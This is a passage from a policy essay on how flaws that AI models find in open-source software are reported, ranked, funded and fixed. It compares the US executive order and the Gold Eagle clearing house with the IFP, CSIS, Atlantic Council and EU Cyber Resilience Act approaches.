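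A developer can then choose to give the government such a model up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" get it, and to select those partners together with the government. The order rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model. Its only criteria for choosing partners are the aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

The order also requires agencies to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The water utility fits the last of these, but the order doesn't mention open source software. To get help this way, the image library's author would have to persuade someone that her hobby project counts as part of the water utility's infrastructure.

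Letting the government go first shortens the trusted partners' head start. If open-weight models keep arriving four to seven months after closed ones, a full 30-day wait would use up 14% to 25% of it. The government might use that time well on its own systems, but it can't release a new version of Windows or OpenSSL.

The order does little to pay for repairs. Its one clause on grants has officials look for existing programmes that could fund people "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would produce more findings.

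### Who reports, ranks and fixes under Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The administration announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) described it as using "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so it apparently has no new funding.

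At launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could submit a flaw through VINCE, the disclosure platform on which Akrites also based its own. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a later alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as telling people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. Gold Eagle seems meant for AI companies and others with many flaws to report. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* then announced a separate CISA platform for 17 September, and said that anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use the new platform after 17 November. A student who finds one flaw in the image library would probably do better to email its author.

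Software does the first sorting of vulnerability reports. According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle screens out duplicates, and reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. Automated tools also rank the reports before analysts at CERT/CC see them, but it is unclear how. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) notes that, as of late July, the administration had not explained how it would set priorities or protect what companies submitted.

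A separate CISA directive requires federal bodies to deal with flaws in order of real-world risk, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026). That is sensible for an agency with a thousand updates to install. But if Gold Eagle ranked flaws the same way, it might favour software that attackers already target and leave an obscure library waiting until someone attacked it.

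A senior White House official told reporters that "a team of industry and government engineers" would triage, prioritise and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official didn't say how large the team would be. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the programme as mainly a way to coordinate work, without power to make companies fix anything. It can't compel volunteers either, so the maintainer would still have to review and release any patch.

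Little is public about what Gold Eagle has delivered. On launch day it was already taking in reports, but its administrators were still building a secure way to pass them on. As of early December, there was apparently no public count of the flaws it had received, the fixes it had produced or the maintainers it had helped. Some of that work would be confidential, but publishing totals wouldn't reveal any particular flaw.

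#### What a clearing house could add

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sees value in a service that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. Such a service could have helped Simon Kelley, who maintains dnsmasq. But Moussouris points out in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the effort will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly.

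Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, thinks checking findings matters less now because companies have become better at it. He thinks the government would be more useful telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This could help the water utility a good deal, especially if the warning named the billing portal, which its staff have heard of, and not just the library.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress made responsible for spreading such warnings. After Log4Shell, the agency hired specialists to work on open source, but it has since lost them. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving too. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director,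 told CyberScoop that the agency was speeding up hiring in critical areas.

Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts either, and reports could wait there for weeks or months. That is arguably better than leaving them in a volunteer maintainer's inbox, because CERT/CC has paid staff to work through them. But if a flaw is dangerous, the maintainer needs to hear about it while the report is still in CERT/CC's queue.

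Companies may also hesitate to report unfixed flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies need clearer legal protection when they report voluntarily. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that shields companies that share information about threats. In February Congress extended that law only to the end of September, and the senior White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without another renewal.

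### What $2.4 billion would pay for

In August 2025, eight months before Project Glasswing, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a much more expensive plan, *Operation Patchlight*. It called for $2.4 billion over three years from government, philanthropy and industry. Open source security would get $1.4 billion: $100 million in the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would fund companies and charities that build AI tools for the people who run critical infrastructure.

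Under the plan, the government would also get AI companies to promise key maintainers early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. In return, it could offer favours such as faster approval for data centres. A company that didn't want to give out accounts could instead use its unreleased models to scan code that maintainers recommended. Separately, companies would provide infrastructure defenders with free or cheap AI worth at least $1 billion a year for five years.

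AI companies have done parts of this without the government, by providing free accounts and scans. Far less funding has arrived for labour. The $12.5 million in grants made in March was about 4% of what IFP wanted for open source in 2026.

IFP recognised that many projects couldn't use early access without help. Under its plan, money would go to non-profits such as Alpha-Omega to pay for choosing projects, running models over their code, generating patches, having people inspect both the flaws and the patches, and telling maintainers about the programme. The plan doesn't specifically mention paying maintainers for the time they spend reviewing and releasing fixes. Its general wording covers the costs of securing "load-bearing" projects, which could include maintainers' time and probably should for one-person projects.

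IFP also refers to a companion proposal, The Great Refactor, which would use AI to rewrite old code in languages that prevent memory errors. That could fix the image library's missing size check and every similar mistake. But the library's author would then have to maintain code she didn't write, possibly in a language she doesn't know.

### Utilities or shared libraries

In their June article on moving beyond Glasswing, Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It has three stages:

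1. **Triage** means deciding which defenders need help first. The civilian priority is "lifeline" services such as energy, water, transport and communications. Planners would also consider how long each service takes to recover, since a damaged water plant might be out for days when a well-protected power grid could be back in hours.
2. **Translation** means turning a model into a tool that a utility can use. National laboratories would build digital copies of control systems so that developers could test tools without risking a real plant. An existing American health programme is already spending more than $40 million on something similar for hospitals.
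3. **Distribution** means getting the tools installed. Engineers would work inside utilities and hospitals that can't afford to hire them, perhaps through a national service scheme.

They say policymakers must prioritise shared software "as well", and give open source as the obvious example. But the stages on building and delivering tools are mostly about operators, and don't explain how an engineer sent to a water utility would help the volunteer whose library the utility runs.

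*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that Congress fund the open source community, small and medium-sized businesses, and infrastructure operators, including local utilities, without ranking them. For open source, CSIS suggests that a non-profit could pool technical knowledge and provide continuing funds while leaving projects independent. The Atlantic Council focuses on open source and places the responsibility on AI companies, which it wants to pay for triage and support maintainers directly.

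| Plan | Who gets priority | Main help | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The government, then partners it helps choose | Early access, a clearing house | Existing federal budgets |
| IFP | Key maintainers for early access, infrastructure defenders for tools | Models, triage, patches, new tools | Government, philanthropy, industry |
| Ee and Kraprayoon | Lifeline services, with shared software alongside | Tested tools, engineers on site | Governments, possibly banks and investors |
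| CSIS | Open source, smaller firms and utilities, unranked | Funds, expertise, patches | Congress and companies |
| Atlantic Council | Open source projects | Triage, direct support, better data | AI companies |

Much of the disagreement is about how many users install a fix. Suppose 1,000 utilities run the image library. Paying someone $60,000 to fix it protects the 300 utilities that install the fix before an attack, at $200 each. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year can visit 20 utilities in that time, at $10,000 each. On these invented figures, the engineer would have to prevent 50 times as much harm at each utility to be as cost-effective.

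That is possible, because an engineer on site can also change default passwords and update hundreds of other programs. Even without that extra work, the engineer would be cheaper per utility if fewer than six of the 1,000 utilities installed the library's fix. Installation is very slow in some sectors, and critical security updates to hospital equipment take an average of 491 days, according to IFP. The case for starting with the library is strong for software that updates quickly, but if hardly anyone updates the equipment, fixing the library achieves little until somebody is paid to install the fix.

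### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU under their own name. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale before then. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA.

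Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the components they use, keep a software bill of materials, and handle flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act places lighter duties on open source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Regulators can't fine stewards. The article on stewards isn't among those that took effect early, so the September rules apply mainly to manufacturers.

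Suppose the contractor sells its billing portal in Europe as software that customers install. Under the Act, the contractor is a manufacturer, but the image library's author isn't, because she gives her code away and makes no money from it. Accepting donations to cover her costs wouldn't change that. She owes the contractor nothing under the Act, which is a relief for volunteers who feared being liable for products that use their code.

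From December 2027, the Act will require the contractor, if it finds the missing size check, to tell the programmer as well as fix its own product. If it writes a patch, it must share the code with her. This addresses the problem of companies repairing their private copies and leaving everyone else exposed. But the contractor does not have to pay her for reviewing and releasing the patch.

The reporting duty could also add to the maintainer's queue. If 50 manufacturers use her library and each finds the same flaw with the same AI tool, all 50 have to report it to her. The duty would work much better with a clearing house that merged the reports and picked the best patch.

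The Act doesn't require any company to fund the open source projects it uses, but it lets the European Commission create voluntary schemes for certifying the security of open source software, and manufacturers could pay for those checks. Companies may also decide that supporting a maintainer is cheaper than handling a library's flaws alone for five years. Aeva Black, formerly of CISA, expects the Act to change practice for anyone who wants to work with Europe. It is too soon to tell whether it will, since only the reporting rules have taken effect.

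American proposals go further on money, but none is law. A commentary in CyberScoop recommends incentives for companies that use open source to contribute money and engineers to repairs, including purchasing rules that reward those that take part. Luta Security would require companies to spend a percentage of their closed source profits on the open source libraries they use. Just 0.1% of $1 billion in profit would be $1 million, which could pay about 16 fixers $60,000 each. But somebody would have to work out which libraries deserved the money, and the image library might not appear in the contractor's records.

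### Defenders outside the United States

European governments have had little influence over the order of access, because the companies with the leading restricted models are American. ENISA, NATO and other foreign organisations got access through Glasswing's June expansion. Britain's AI Security Institute also gets models to test, but its job is to assess them, not to repair British software. Foreign maintainers can now apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes as individuals, but American export controls in June showed that this access could end quickly.

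The executive order neither bars foreign partners nor mentions allies. If developers follow its voluntary process, American agencies will help choose who gets the next model early. In its April plan, OpenAI proposed extending its programme to allied democracies over time. Ee and Kraprayoon support this, but argue that allies also need adapted tools and engineers. The EU has more influence over companies' duties than over who gets access to models, since its Act applies to American companies that sell software in Europe.

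### Should the criteria be public?

Vaibhav Garg of Comcast has called for a public, transparent process for choosing who gets early access. CSIS makes a related argument that the criteria, process and reasons behind the government's reviews of new models should be public. With published criteria, the image library's author could see whether she qualified and what evidence to send. Outsiders could also notice if the rules left out a group, such as one-person projects.

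Agreeing on rules takes time, which matters because a head start may last only four months. But Anthropic's verification programme has published conditions and still aims to answer applicants quickly. Clear rules can also save time by deterring applicants who have no chance. A long appeals process would be a bigger problem than the rules.

Secrecy matters more for the names of organisations than for the criteria used to choose them. A list of water utilities that needed urgent help would be useful to an attacker, and so would a list of those the government had turned down. Officials could publish the criteria and totals immediately, and withhold the names until the organisations had installed their fixes. The Atlantic Council makes a similar case for data about scans, which AI companies could combine and anonymise without revealing any flaw before its disclosure deadline.

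Governments also have political reasons to favour some defenders over others. When Mythos 5 returned after the export controls in June, selected American organisations got it first, with government approval. That choice may have had good security reasons, but outsiders can't check without public criteria. Like most executive orders, the June order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a utility or maintainer that was refused access couldn't use it to challenge the decision. Public criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, though legislators might still lobby to have their local industries added.

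A harder problem is that a government may want to keep some flaws for itself. CSIS notes that American national security agencies have occasionally kept zero-days for intelligence work. By most accounts, the NSA used a flaw in Windows for years before its attack tool leaked in 2017. Others then used the tool in WannaCry, malware that disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA now advises the Treasury on the clearing house, and the June order sets no deadline for telling a maintainer about a flaw.

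There is no public evidence that any agency has held back a Gold Eagle report. Agencies may also be less tempted to do so than they were, because if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, and a flaw that others might soon find is of little use for spying. But finders who suspect the government will keep their reports secret may stop sending them, even if the suspicion is wrong.

Europe had the same argument in 2023, when dozens of security experts warned that the 24-hour rule in the draft Cyber Resilience Act would give governments a store of unfixed flaws that spies could use and criminals could steal. The final Act limits the rule to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which makes the store smaller and less useful for spying. Gold Eagle takes in flaws that nobody has exploited yet, so a break-in there could do more damage. Moussouris suggests that attackers would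 rather target a single database that might hold flaws in a thousand projects than attack those projects one by one.

Publishing the criteria for access would do nothing about withheld flaws. It would be better to require the clearing house to report every confirmed flaw to the maintainer within a few days, and to have an outside inspector count any exceptions. The programmer might not be able to fix the missing size check that week, but she could at least warn people not to use her library to open images from strangers.
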